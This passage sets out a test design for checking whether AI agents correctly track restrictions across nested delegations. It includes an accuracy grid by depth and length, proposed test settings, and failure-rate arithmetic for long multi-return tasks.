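A more relevant test would generate records of delegations like the payments example, with a program keeping track of the correct restrictions. After some of the returns, the model would have to say whether the agent now in control may take a particular action. The tester would vary depth and length separately, as He did for small transformers that evaluated logical formulas. Those models learned from formulas with at most five operators. Part of the resulting grid, with accuracy in per cent, looks like this:

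| Depth | 5 operators | 6 operators | 7 operators | 10 operators | 13 operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 86 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| 5 | 98 | 82 | 57 | 62 | 56 |
| 6 | – | 64 | 54 | 54 | 58 |
| 7 | – | – | 48 | 51 | 52 |

He reports an average correlation of −0.92 between accuracy and depth, against −0.21 between accuracy and length. In the grid, accuracy at depth 4 falls 30 points between five operators and seven, after which longer formulas make little further difference. With seven operators, accuracy falls 22 points between depth 4 and depth 7. A correlation measures how steadily accuracy falls, not how far, so testers should publish the result for each cell.

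For a system that normally delegates three levels deep, a reasonable design might be:

| Feature | Settings | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12 | cover normal use and go well beyond it |
| Length | 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens | separate length from depth |
| Filler | ordinary text in some cases, completed delegations in others | test whether closed levels still affect the answer |
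| Closing cue | a return message, an expiry time, a reported failure or a change of speaker | avoid reliance on one phrase |
| Distractors | quoted orders, false claims that a task is over, similar restrictions from closed levels | test whether the model can tell where a statement belongs |
| Questions | one about a restriction that has just ended, one about each restriction still open | catch models that always refuse or always agree |

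Some cases should have no closing cue, so that the correct answer is that the restriction still applies. Parallel delegations belong in a separate grid because they have no single stack depth. A further control would list the current restrictions just before the question. If a model that failed without the list now answers correctly, it probably had trouble tracking the restrictions; if it still fails, it has trouble applying them even when they are listed.

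Seven depths and four lengths make 28 cells, so 300 cases per cell would take 8,400 cases. By the 3/N rule, a cell with no failures probably has a failure rate below 1%. Making such a claim about all 28 cells at once with 95% confidence requires raising the limit to about 2.1%.

The published result should give the number of cases and failures in each cell, and count restrictions the model dropped separately from those it kept applying after their task ended. It should also state whether the model could write out its reasoning and whether other software tracked the open tasks. The score should appear with the tested range, for example "depths 1 to 12, up to 128,000 tokens, one delegation at a time".

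### Many returns in one task

A low failure rate per return can add up over a long task. If each return succeeds 99.5% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting 40 returns right is 0.995^40, or about 82%. To succeed on 99% of such tasks, the system must fail on no more than about one return in 4,000. Showing a failure rate that low by random testing would take roughly 12,000 returns without a failure.

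*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the same formula to instructions passed down a chain. If each handoff loses 3% of the original intent, five handoffs lose about 14.1% and ten lose about 26.3%. The 3% is assumed for illustration. In *MasDrift*, most losses occurred at the first handoff, which suggests that losses aren't spread evenly.

Errors at returns may not be independent either. If a model closes the wrong level once, its later answers may all be wrong too. Suppose one task in 200 goes wrong at all 40 returns and the other 199 go perfectly. The average success per return is still 99.5%, and 99.5% of tasks have no errors. If the average is the same but no task has more than one error, only 80% of tasks have no errors. With the same score per return, a model could therefore complete anywhere from 80% to 99.5% of tasks correctly, so a tester also has to run whole tasks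 with as many returns as the system will face in use.
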